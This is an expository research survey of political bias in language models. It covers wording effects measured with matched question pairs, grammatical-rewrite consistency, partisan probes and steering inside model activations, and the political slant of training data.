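A correlation across topics mixes the effect of a topic's words with the effect of everything else about the topic. A researcher can separate them by asking a model the same policy question twice, once with each side's term for the policy. Both versions share the same gap between the parties' opinions, the same amount of training text on the topic, and any post-training that concerns it, so none of these can explain a difference between the two answers. The shortage of topics also matters less, because one topic can supply many pairs of questions.

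The difference between the two answers is the wording effect. It can be large on a topic where the model has no default lean, if the two sides' terms push its answers equally far in opposite directions.

### How to build a matched pair

Both versions of a question should propose the same policy and differ only in the contested terms. "Congress should repeal the death tax" and "Congress should keep the estate tax" would be a bad pair, because a model that agrees with most statements would agree with both and appear to change sides. If both versions use "repeal", the tendency to agree affects both scores and largely cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

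Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built a dataset of such pairs, POLI-SHIFT, for *Framing the Narrative*. One pair asks whether Britain should give Ukraine military assistance. The first version refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". A language model generated candidate terms, which the researchers reviewed. The researchers judged for themselves which side uses each term, whereas Gentzkow and Shapiro counted uses of "death tax" in Congress.

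### Ten models and ten topics

POLI-SHIFT covers ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some topics apply to only one or two of the countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. Each combination has five matched pairs per answer format. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three closed ones. They ran every prompt five times.

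In the forced-choice format, models rated a statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the open-ended format, they answered a question in at most 50 words. Three of the tested models (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) then scored every answer on the same scale, without being told which model had written it. The researchers used the median of the three scores, which correlated at 0.85 with the median of three human ratings on a sample of 200 answers.

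For each topic, the researchers made one side the high end of the scale. This was generally the liberal side, as models moved towards it when the user claimed to be liberal. The wording effect is the average score when the question uses the high-end side's terms minus the average score when it uses the other side's. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which models answered ordinary survey questions from users who described themselves as liberal or conservative.

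| Model | Wording effect, forced choice | Wording effect, open-ended | Liberal–conservative user gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | Too few answers |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.48 |
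| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (closed) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (closed) | 0.16 | 0.25 | Too few answers |

All 20 wording effects are in the predicted direction and statistically significant, and they average 0.74 points. Chance variation between runs can't explain them. Command A gave almost exactly the same forced-choice answer every time it received the same prompt, but its answers differed by 1.19 points when the prompt used one side's terms rather than the other's.

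If rewording a question changes the answer from 5 to 4, the wording effect is one point, but both answers still support the policy. The reversal rate counts only pairs whose answers fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. It was 16.9 percent for the open-weight models (24.0 percent in forced choice and 9.8 percent in open-ended output) and 4.2 percent for the closed models (7.3 and 1.2 percent, respectively).

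Openness may not explain the difference in reversal rates. GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9 percent of forced-choice pairs, close to the open-weight average, while the other two closed models reversed on less than 1 percent. The closed models are also newer than most of the open-weight ones. A model with a low reversal rate can still be somewhat sensitive to wording, because its answers can shift near the midpoint without crossing it.

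The exact rates for open-ended output depend heavily on the judge, ranging from 7.8 to 20.5 percent for the open-weight models when a single judge scored the answers. The direction of the reversals is much more certain. Across all ten models, 7.2 percent of open-ended pairs reversed towards the side whose term was in the question, and 0.3 percent reversed the other way. This is good evidence that models respond to the political associations of the terms, because arbitrary sensitivity to wording would have produced similar rates in both directions.

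The researchers had predicted larger effects in open-ended output, but for contested terms the effect was larger in forced choice for nine of the ten models. Open-ended output may let a model mention both sides or substitute its own term. The difference may not come from the format alone, because models rated a statement in one format and answered a question in the other.

### Premises and user biographies

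Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested premises, which are claims that favour one side. One premise was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and an opposing one was that immigration lowers wages and takes Americans' jobs. The average effect was 1.14 points, larger than for contested terms. In the open-ended format, the researchers asked how immigrants contribute more or how immigration lowers wages. A model answering such a question will usually explain why the claim is true, which probably accounts for much of the effect in that format.

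The forced-choice premise effect is weaker evidence about wording than the matched pairs are, because the liberal and conservative statements make different factual claims, and a model could have been surer of one than of the other. The researchers reversed the scores for conservative statements, so a model that agreed with the liberal claim and disagreed equally strongly with the conservative one would show no effect. The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 with liberal statements and 2.47 with conservative ones. Reversing 2.47 on a five-point scale gives 3.53, which is 0.76 below 4.29.

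For the biographies, the researchers invented 2,700 users who differed in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology mattered most for every model they could analyse. The other four attributes had little effect.

So a contested term may work as a clue to who is asking. A user who writes "the Kiev regime" reveals something about their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel shifted models' answers by changing only the asker's stated identity. Even an affiliation with a progressive or conservative think tank had some effect, though a smaller one than a party label. If contested terms work the same way, the models that adapt most to a user's stated ideology should also have the largest wording effects. Across the eight models with both measurements, the forced-choice wording effect and the ideology gap correlate at only about 0.24. The correlation would be about 0.71 without Qwen, which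 barely reacted to contested terms but adapted to stated ideology more than any other model. Eight models are too few to establish whether contested terms work this way.

A comparison of two generations of the same model suggests that sensitivity to the user's politics and sensitivity to wording are at least partly separate. From Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, the gap between liberal and conservative users grew from 1.11 to 1.47 points, but the forced-choice wording effect hardly changed.

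### Why immigration moved so little

The vocabulary explanation predicts large wording effects on topics where the two sides' words differ most. The table shows the average effect across all ten models and the number of matched pairs per format.

| Topic | Pairs | Forced choice | Open-ended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 15 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Gun control | 5 | 1.36 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
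| Ukraine | 15 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Health care | 15 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Climate | 15 | 1.08 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Abortion | 10 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| LGBT+ rights | 15 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Brexit | 5 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Indigenous rights | 5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Immigration | 15 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Immigration is a problem for the vocabulary explanation. Its vocabulary had one of the largest increases in partisanship in Congress, and "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" are probably the best-known rival terms in American politics. Yet immigration has the smallest effect, measured on as many pairs as the effect for Gaza. The results for gun control, Brexit and Indigenous rights are less certain because each is based on only five pairs, so one unusual pair could change it considerably.

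Wording also had little effect on responses about immigration in a different experiment, in which Chalkidis compared two sets of prompts that were both meant to be neutral. Averaged over three kinds of request, the choice of prompts changed GPT 5.4 mini's lean by 1.16 points on climate change and 0.99 on Ukraine, but by only 0.18 on immigration. The change was even smaller on Israel and Palestine, at 0.12 points, whereas Gaza has the largest effect in POLI-SHIFT.

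Familiarity might explain the immigration result, but it doesn't explain the pattern across topics. People have argued in print for years about what to call immigrants without legal status, so training data probably includes many texts that treat the two terms as names for the same group. The names for the two sides of the abortion debate are just as familiar, yet the effect for abortion is about average. Familiarity also doesn't explain why Indigenous rights has the second-smallest effect.

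The evidence is mostly against another explanation, that models have such a firm default stance on immigration that a single term can't move them. Models lean clearly and consistently on climate change, yet its wording effect is nearly three times as large as immigration's. Ceron and colleagues found that models generally took no clear stance on restricting migration, even when counting only the statements that passed all the reliability tests. When Chalkidis asked GPT 5.4 mini for information or an opinion in a prompt that favoured immigration, its answers moved 0.78 to 1.62 points in favour of immigration. They stayed much closer to neutral when the prompt favoured restrictions. The model's answers on immigration can therefore move a long way in one direction, but moving them seems to take more than a change of term.

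Developers may also have trained their models to treat the two immigration terms alike. But the result is an average over ten models, so developers in several parts of the world would have had to do this. Refusals roughly indicate which topics developers consider sensitive. In the biography test, Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 72 percent of the prompts about abortion, and abortion was also the topic that GPT-6 Luna and Gemini refused most. Yet the wording effect for abortion was not unusually small. This is only weak evidence against the training explanation, because training a model to refuse is different from training it to answer consistently.

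The choice of terms is the most plausible explanation. In the Ukraine pair, the terms imply different things about who caused the war and whether Ukraine's government is legitimate, and both matter to anyone deciding whether to send weapons. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" both indicate that the people lack legal permission, and differ mainly in tone. The choice of terms could also explain why answers about Gaza changed so much in one experiment and so little in the other, which used different terms. Researchers could test this by asking people who haven't seen the models' answers to rate how much each pair's terms imply about the facts. If the ratings predicted the wording effects, the ranking of topics would mostly reflect which terms the researchers chose.

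Large wording effects also don't coincide with strong default leans. Gun control has the second-largest wording effect, but models lean only slightly and inconsistently on it. This fits the idea that a model is easy to push in both directions when the two sides use different words for a topic. It doesn't explain why models lean so strongly on health care, where wording has a smaller effect.

### Terms that carry claims

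The main limit of these experiments is that contested terms can differ in connotation and presupposition as well as in political association. "Unprovoked" presupposes that Ukraine did nothing to cause the invasion. A reader who accepts this has more reason to support military aid, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to the word's meaning. People's survey answers can also change with how a question describes an issue.

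Macmillan-Scott and colleagues originally planned to keep the meaning of each pair constant. They later narrowed their claim to sensitivity to politically loaded wording, because some of the terms also characterize the issue differently. Swapping contested terms therefore changes more than the wording, and the measured effect combines the model's response to a term's political associations with its response to what the term implies.

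### Six grammatical rewrites

Grammatical rewrites avoid most of this problem. Huang and colleagues used six kinds of rewrite on 239 policy statements that Ceron and colleagues had collected from European voting questionnaires. The table shows each kind applied to "Congress should repeal the estate tax."

| Rewrite | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Reversed | Congress should not repeal the estate tax. |
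| Opposite | Reversed | Congress should retain the estate tax. |
| Passive | Kept | The estate tax should be repealed by Congress. |
| *It*-cleft | Kept | It is the estate tax that Congress should repeal. |
| *Wh*-cleft | Kept | What Congress should repeal is the estate tax. |
| Support verb | Kept | Congress should carry out a repeal of the estate tax. |

Each model rated every version 30 times on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted a model as having a stance if its average rating was clearly on one side of neutral. A flip was a pair of inconsistent stances, such as agreeing with both a statement and its negation, or agreeing with a statement but disagreeing with its passive form. The last column shows the flip rate for versions that combined a negation with an opposite, as in "Congress should not retain the estate tax", which restores the original meaning.

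| Model | Clear stances | Flip rates, single rewrites | Flip rate, negated opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Nearly all | 3.5–27.0% | 32.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Just over half | 0–19.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54–68% | 0–23.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40–56% | 0–14.3% | 6.5% |

The larger model in each family flipped less often. But it also gave fewer clear answers, so some of the improvement may come from models staying near neutral on difficult statements.

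Rewrites that reversed a statement's meaning caused more flips than rewrites that kept it, but they are difficult for people too. Ceron and colleagues gave six students 50 statements and their rewrites. The students' answers to statements and their negations had an average Cohen's kappa of −0.69, where −1 would mean that they always reversed their answer. The best models in that study, which are now old, reached only −0.36. On paraphrases, the largest model was about as consistent as the students (0.89 against 0.90).

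### Policy content, phrasing and chance

Flip rates ignore changes in strength, so Huang and colleagues also split the variance of the scores into three parts. They adapted a method from Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, who wanted to know whether models respond to what users want or to how they phrase it. In the version for policy statements,

total variance = variance between policies + variance between phrasings of the same policy + variance between repeated answers to the same prompt

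Suppose a model's average score is 2 for one phrasing of a proposal and 3 for another. For a second proposal, the two phrasings average 5 and 6. The proposals average 2.5 and 5.5, so the variance between proposals is 2.25. Each phrasing's score is half a point from its proposal's average, so the phrasing variance is 0.25. If repeated answers to the same prompt also have a variance of 0.25, the total is 2.75. The content of the proposals then accounts for 82 percent of the variance, and phrasing and chance account for 9 percent each.

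Kunievsky and Evans tested five models on estimation questions about subjects such as travel and personal finance. They made paraphrases by translating each question through several languages and back into English. Differences in what the user wanted explained about 20 percent of the variance in answers for the two smallest models and about 50 percent for the larger ones. But the larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. A translation can subtly change a question's meaning, and the method would then attribute the effect of that change to phrasing.

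The next table shows approximate shares for the political statements, calculated from the values Huang and colleagues published for the four rewrites that keep the meaning.

| Model | Policy content | Phrasing | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73–91% | 7–24% | 2–3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–90% | 8–24% | 2–3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61–78% | 13–29% | 8–10% |
| Qwen3 14B | 68–87% | 7–25% | 7–8% |

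Policy content had the largest share for every model and rewrite. Phrasing came second in nearly every case, and the clefts had more effect than the support verbs. However, policies differ in vocabulary, so a model that responded only to word associations could also give them different scores. A large share for policy content shows that the subject of a statement matters more than its grammar, but it does not show how the model processes that subject.

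For negations and opposites, phrasing accounted for about as much variance as policy, or more, in most models. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to capture the reversed meaning, but the published formula compares the raw scores of the two versions, so a model that correctly answered 6 to a statement and 2 to its negation would have a high phrasing variance. Flip rates are the better measure for these rewrites.

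Amayuelas and colleagues found that most of the variation in models' neutral passages was between prompts on the same topic, but they scored each passage relative to the same model's arguments for and against. This scoring largely removes differences in how much a model supports each policy, and the policy part measures those differences.

### Locating the change inside the model

Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to find where in the model a rewrite affects the answer. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers that each update a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. They ran the model on the original statement and saved its activations. They then ran it on the rewritten statement, but at one layer replaced the activations of the prompt's last token with the saved ones. If this restored the original answer, the replaced activations were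 enough to carry the difference between the two statements.

They measured this with a restoration score:

*R* = 1 − (distance from the original answer after patching) / (distance before patching)

The distance measures how much the probabilities of the seven possible ratings differ. If a rewrite moved the answer by 1 point and patching reduced the difference to 0.2, *R* would be 0.8. An *R* of 1 means patching fully restored the original answer, and a negative *R* means patching increased the difference.

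Patching had the strongest effect when the researchers replaced the whole output of a middle-to-late layer. Replacing only the attention or feed-forward output had a much weaker effect. The pattern was similar for rewrites that kept the meaning and rewrites that reversed it, so both kinds seem to affect the final answer through a similar mechanism.

The model calculates its rating from the last token's activations in the final layer, so replacing all of them there must restore the original answer. It is more informative that patching already works in the middle layers but not in the early ones, which suggests that the relevant difference reaches the last token partway through the model. The experiment doesn't show where the model first registers the rewrite, because the researchers patched only the last token. They also patched only grammatical rewrites and opposites, so changing "estate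 tax" to "death tax" might affect the answer through a different mechanism.

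## Looking for partisanship inside the model

Several studies have found directions in models' activations that separate Republicans from Democrats, and shifting a model's activations along such a direction changes the political slant of its output. It is less clear whether these directions represent political positions or only the subjects and phrases typical of each party.

### Activations and probes

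In each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B calculates a list of 4,096 activations for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Each layer also contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head has its own shorter list of activations.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. To build one, a researcher runs the model on texts by known Republicans and Democrats, saves the activations, and looks for weights that give Republican texts high scores and Democratic texts low ones:

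score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *wₙhₙ*

Here each *h* is an activation and each *w* is its weight. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 1 and −2. A text with activations of 3 and 1 would score 1, and one with activations of 1 and 2 would score −3. The partisan direction is the line through activation space along which the score rises fastest.

If a probe works on texts outside its training data, a simple calculation can recover the party from the model's activations. Success on the training texts proves very little. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 others. With thousands of activations per prompt, a probe can fit almost any labels on 48 prompts. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of probe on harmless pairs of topics, such as food and technology, to see whether it would do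 equally well.

Even if a probe works on new texts, the model may not use the information the probe detects, and that information may not be about political positions. Suppose Republicans posted 80 percent of the tweets about border security and Democrats posted 80 percent of the tweets about voting rights. A probe that detected only the subject would correctly identify the author's party for 80 percent of these tweets.

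### Predicting how legislators vote

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. The prompts were identical except for the name. The researchers saved the activations before the model wrote anything, and trained a separate probe on each attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. This score is based on votes in Congress and runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

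For politicians left out of the training, the best head in each model reached a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on randomly shuffled scores. More flexible probes did hardly any better than linear ones, which suggests that the information lies along a straight line.

But a probe could reach this correlation by detecting only each politician's party. If the parties are equally large and every Republican votes more conservatively than every Democrat, party membership alone gives a rank correlation of about 0.87. Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within each party, which would show whether the activations distinguish a moderate Republican from a very conservative one. Some models can make this distinction when asked. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023), a GPT model's placements of senators correlated with DW-NOMINATE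 at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties.

Much of the information also comes from recognizing the politician's name. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and added a control in which the models reversed the letters of each name. The best heads still reached 0.68 to 0.77 with this control, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 when the prompt asked for a political statement. Neither prompt contains the politician's own words, so the probes can't be detecting partisan phrases in the text. But the models could have associated each name with words that appear near it in the training data.

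The probes also worked on news outlets without further training. Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements from 400 outlets, and the probes' predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with slant ratings from politically balanced groups of analysts. The direction therefore captures more than a memorized list of legislators' scores.

To find out whether the direction affects output, Kim and colleagues added it to the activations while the models wrote about nine issues, pushing the models towards the liberal or the conservative side. Researchers call this steering. GPT-4o rated the politics of the 1,134 resulting texts, and its ratings correlated with the steering at 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. When steered to the right, Llama 2 wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman, although it had just said that people should be able to marry whomever they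 choose.

Steering also changed Llama 2's arguments about events after its training data ended. The researchers gave it a factual summary of a 2024 law on nuclear energy. The model supported the law in both cases, but it emphasized climate change and marginalized communities when steered left, and independence from Russia and China when steered right. Swapping one party's terms for the other's wouldn't produce this difference. But each set of reasons has its own typical vocabulary, so the example doesn't show whether steering acts on political positions or on the words associated with them.

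The same experiments show why being able to predict ideology from an attention head doesn't prove that the model uses that head when it writes about politics. Some heads in Llama 2's later layers predicted ideology almost as well as the best ones, yet steering the later layers had practically no effect on the political slant of its output.

The direction doesn't control all political behaviour either. Zhang (2025) found in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that pushing Llama 2 to the left made it label more of other people's statements as conservative, as a liberal reader might. In most of the tests, the same push made Llama 3.1 8B label more of them as liberal. Steering had little effect on which presidential candidate the models chose when they played a liberal or conservative voter.

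### The partisan direction in congressional tweets

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used politicians' writing instead of their votes, drawing on 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the post-trained version of the model, which party each tweet came from, it answered correctly 64.4 percent of the time.

Tam then trained a separate probe on each layer and measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

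| Layers | AUC on held-out tweets |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 and later | 0.92–0.945 |

At layer 18, which Tam chose for the interventions, the AUC was 0.945 on the full set of tweets and 0.935 on held-out ones.

With an AUC of 0.945, the probe would label about 84 percent of tweets correctly, judging by the averages and spreads of its scores. That is well above the model's 64.4 percent, and Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. Tam points out that many tweets have no partisan content, such as one senator's annual "Happy Festivus," but those tweets are as hard for the probe as for the model, so they can't explain the gap.

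A simpler explanation is that the probe was trained on very many labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples. Tam doesn't report the fair comparison, which would be a classifier trained on word counts from the same tweets. If that classifier did about as well, the probe's high AUC would not be evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

Tam interprets the rise from near chance in the first layers as a sign that the model builds an abstract representation of politics. However, the probes appear to use only the activations of a tweet's last token. In the first layers, these mostly reflect the token itself, which could be a full stop. The rise shows that information from the rest of the tweet reaches the last token, but that information could simply be about which words the tweet uses.

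Tam also doesn't mention keeping each member's tweets together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If the same person's tweets were in both sets, the probe could have learned personal habits. Gentzkow and colleagues avoided this error with their leave-out estimate.

### What changed under steering

Tam steered the model on 150 prompts about contested issues, and on some of them its stance reversed. When steered left, it wrote that Medicare for All would give everyone comprehensive coverage, but when steered right, it wrote that the plan would be "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a $15 minimum wage, it cited benefits to workers when steered left and costs to families when steered right.

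On other prompts, steering changed only the tone and style of argument. The model produced arguments against repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right, but the leftward version quoted a Democratic politician and the rightward version cited medical associations. It described Bernie Sanders as a champion of the working class or as part of "the radical left", depending on the direction. Many of the steered texts attributed invented statements to real people whose politics roughly matched the direction of steering.

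Steering also affected some prompts that don't mention politics. When asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. But its answers about which car to buy and the best energy source for a home showed no political change. The two answers about home energy were almost identical, even though energy policy divides the parties. These results suggest that steering doesn't insert partisan language everywhere, but the evidence is limited to one prompt on each subject.

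The effects were also less predictable than these examples suggest. On a prompt about adding justices to the Supreme Court, a largely Democratic proposal, the leftward response described the idea as a grave threat to democracy, while the rightward response described it as constitutional. Tam acknowledges in a later paper that steering sometimes produced the opposite of the expected politics. *The Amplifying Mirror* doesn't report how often responses to the 150 prompts changed as expected, or what happens when the model is steered equally far in a random direction. Without those results, it is hard to tell how much of the change is specific to the partisan direction.

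### Splitting the direction into features

A probe finds a direction but doesn't show what the direction consists of. For this, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a direction called a feature, each *z* measures how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Nearly all the *z* values are zero for any given text. The training uses no party labels, so researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, and cautions that the autoencoder's features may not be a complete list.

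Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which at most 64 were active for any tweet. A classifier using only these features reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, so the features kept most of the information about party. Five of the ten most informative features each responded almost entirely to tweets from one party. The 30 tweets that most activated one of them were all Republican attacks on the administration over subjects such as the IRS and immigration enforcement. Another feature's top 30 were all Democratic tweets about voting rights and democracy.

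Tam thinks these features look more like talking points than word statistics. But a talking point is a subject discussed in familiar phrases, so the features could be detecting the subject or the phrases. It would help to know whether the voting-rights feature also responds to a Republican tweet that uses the same words to argue for stricter rules.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam's comparison of the model before and after post-training, applied the same probe to 84 new prompts. The post-trained model's activations mostly scored slightly Republican, although its answers were balanced. The feature that added most to this score clearly responded to numbered points, citations and statistics rather than to policy. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam examined for it. The five recognizably political features were inactive on all 84 prompts, so a feature that helps separate tweets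 may be inactive when the model answers a question.

### Topic, vocabulary or position

Tam's results could come from the subjects each party chooses or from the words it uses. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) explains that this problem predates language models, because the word patterns early programs used to detect ideology also overlap with topics. In Congress, the words members use on a topic reveal more about their party than their choice of topic does, so vocabulary may be harder to rule out. Three tests would separate these possibilities.

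| Test | What success would rule out | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test the probe within one topic | Choice of topic | Partly, on other data |
| Test the probe on topics left out of its training | Choice of topic and phrases specific to a topic | Not for party in these studies |
| Swap party phrases and keep the position | Dependence on those phrases | Not in these studies |

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing for partisanship within a single topic. They had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines, then trained separate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. In eight models, the best probes labelled 92 to 96 percent of held-out statements correctly on average. Both sides covered the same events, so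 the choice of subject can't explain this accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote the statements from keywords such as "equality" and "market", so the two sides probably used quite different words.

Amayuelas and colleagues also fitted a separate probe for each combination of model, language and topic. In 94.9 percent of the 2,464 combinations, passages for a position scored higher on average than passages against it. However, these probes used numerical summaries that other models had produced from the finished passages, so they provide no evidence about the activations of the model that wrote the passages.

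*Topic Aware Probing* (2024) provides a method for testing a probe on unseen topics. The researcher trains the probe on one topic, then compares its results on new texts about that topic with its results on other topics. A large drop on the other topics means that the probe depends on the topic it was trained on. With Tam's data, a researcher could train on every topic except health care and then test on health care. Even if the probe succeeded, it might be relying on general partisan language, such as the names of opponents, so the researcher should remove those names first.

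The phrase swap is the most direct test of the vocabulary explanation. It should vary the term and the position independently, as in this invented example of probe scores, where higher means more Republican:

| | "estate tax" | "death tax" |
|---|---|---|
| Congress should keep the … | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Congress should repeal the … | −0.02 | 0.06 |

Changing the term raises the score by 0.08, and changing the position raises it by only 0.03, so this probe would mainly be detecting vocabulary. If changing the position had the larger effect with both terms, the direction would have to encode something about what the sentence proposes. A researcher would need many such sets of sentences, because "keep the death tax" is an unusual phrase and could produce an odd score by itself.

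### Whether some topics lie closer to the partisan direction

Tam also tried removing the partisan direction from the activations while the model was writing. The model then described Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it still criticized Medicare for All in conservative terms and opposed the repeal of Obamacare. Tam suggests that some topics may lie closer to the direction than others, so removing it would take away most of the lean on those topics and leave much of it on the rest. The lean may also be spread throughout the model, or return in later layers. A few examples are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

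Other research suggests that topics may differ. Hu and colleagues found that a single left-right probe lost accuracy on statements from outside sources, while their probes for separate areas stayed accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. Steering worked well on immigration even though contested terms had little effect on that topic in POLI-SHIFT. This may mean that the direction contains more than the associations of those terms, although the two experiments used different models.

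In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of four models on each of six topics. They then recorded which neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward layers, differed between the copies. About 4.35 percent were general neurons, which differed on every topic, and about 0.65 percent were specific to individual topics. Copying the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning copy into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly affected their own topic. Models therefore seem to have both shared and separate components for political stance. But the copies learned each side's wording along with its positions, so these neurons may partly reflect wording.

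The shared part may also affect topics unequally. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), a model trained on right-leaning answers about guns gave right-leaning answers to 88 percent of questions about guns, 55 percent about the economy, 39 percent about immigration and 18 percent about gender. Some of this variation may come from how far left the model started on each topic.

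To test Tam's suggestion, a researcher could train a probe for each topic and compare its direction with that of a general probe, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The general probe should leave out the topic under comparison and use equal numbers of tweets from the others, or it will lie closest to whatever politicians tweet about most. Topics with few tweets produce noisy probes, which look dissimilar to everything. To estimate this effect, the researcher could train two probes on separate halves of a topic's tweets and measure how similar they are when they differ only by noise.

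The researcher would then remove the general direction while the model answered many questions on each topic, measure how much of the original lean disappeared, and compare that with the effect of removing a random direction. Finally, the researcher would check whether the topics with the most divided vocabularies lie closest to the general direction, as the vocabulary explanation predicts. This check would again need a wide range of topics.

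## Tracing the lean to training data and post-training

A model could acquire a lean from the text it learns to predict, from post-training, or from both. To find the source of a model's lean on a topic, researchers measure the political opinions in the training text, compare a base model with its post-trained version, and examine the reward models that score answers. Most developers keep their training data private, so the best evidence comes from a few small open models.

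### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sampled the data used to train OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, three open models that share no training text. For OLMo 3, the researchers also had the post-training data, which consist of example responses and the preference pairs used for direct preference optimization.

Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Well over 90 percent were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics.

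| Data | Used for | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of the prediction stage | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of the prediction stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, prediction stage | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, prediction stage | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example responses | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
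| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

These shares are a poor test of the vocabulary explanation, because the labelling models were told to look for partisan terms as well as policy positions. Their instructions listed "death tax" and "pro-life" as right-leaning, and "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as left-leaning. A neutral guide to the estate tax, which has to use the official name, could therefore count as left-leaning. The models also erred in the other direction on news articles that people had already labelled, finding 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

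As a check, the researchers counted documents from well-known American news sites and found that between 80 and 86 percent came from left-leaning outlets. But their list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the share would have been 79 percent if every outlet had contributed equally. The imbalance may simply reflect which news sites are popular.

Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and housing, while right-leaning ones dealt more with taxation, Christianity, guns and abortion law. Finished models have no strong, consistent lean on guns or abortion, perhaps because conservatives wrote more of the text about them. Taxation fits this explanation less well, since models lean clearly towards the Democrats on economic questions.

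### Do the data and the model take the same stances?

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. Its instructions did not list partisan terms, so these results are more useful here. The terms could still have influenced the results somewhat, because the first classifier appears to have selected the documents.

The stance of a dataset on a policy is

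stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* and *O* are the numbers of documents for and against it. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. The researchers measured the models' stances with the 239 European policy statements that Ceron and colleagues had collected, drawing 2,160 answers to each.

Across the eight policies, the stances of the OLMo 3 base model correlated at 0.92 with those in Dolma 3. The correlation was 0.96 for the version trained on example responses and 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia, which often gave invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

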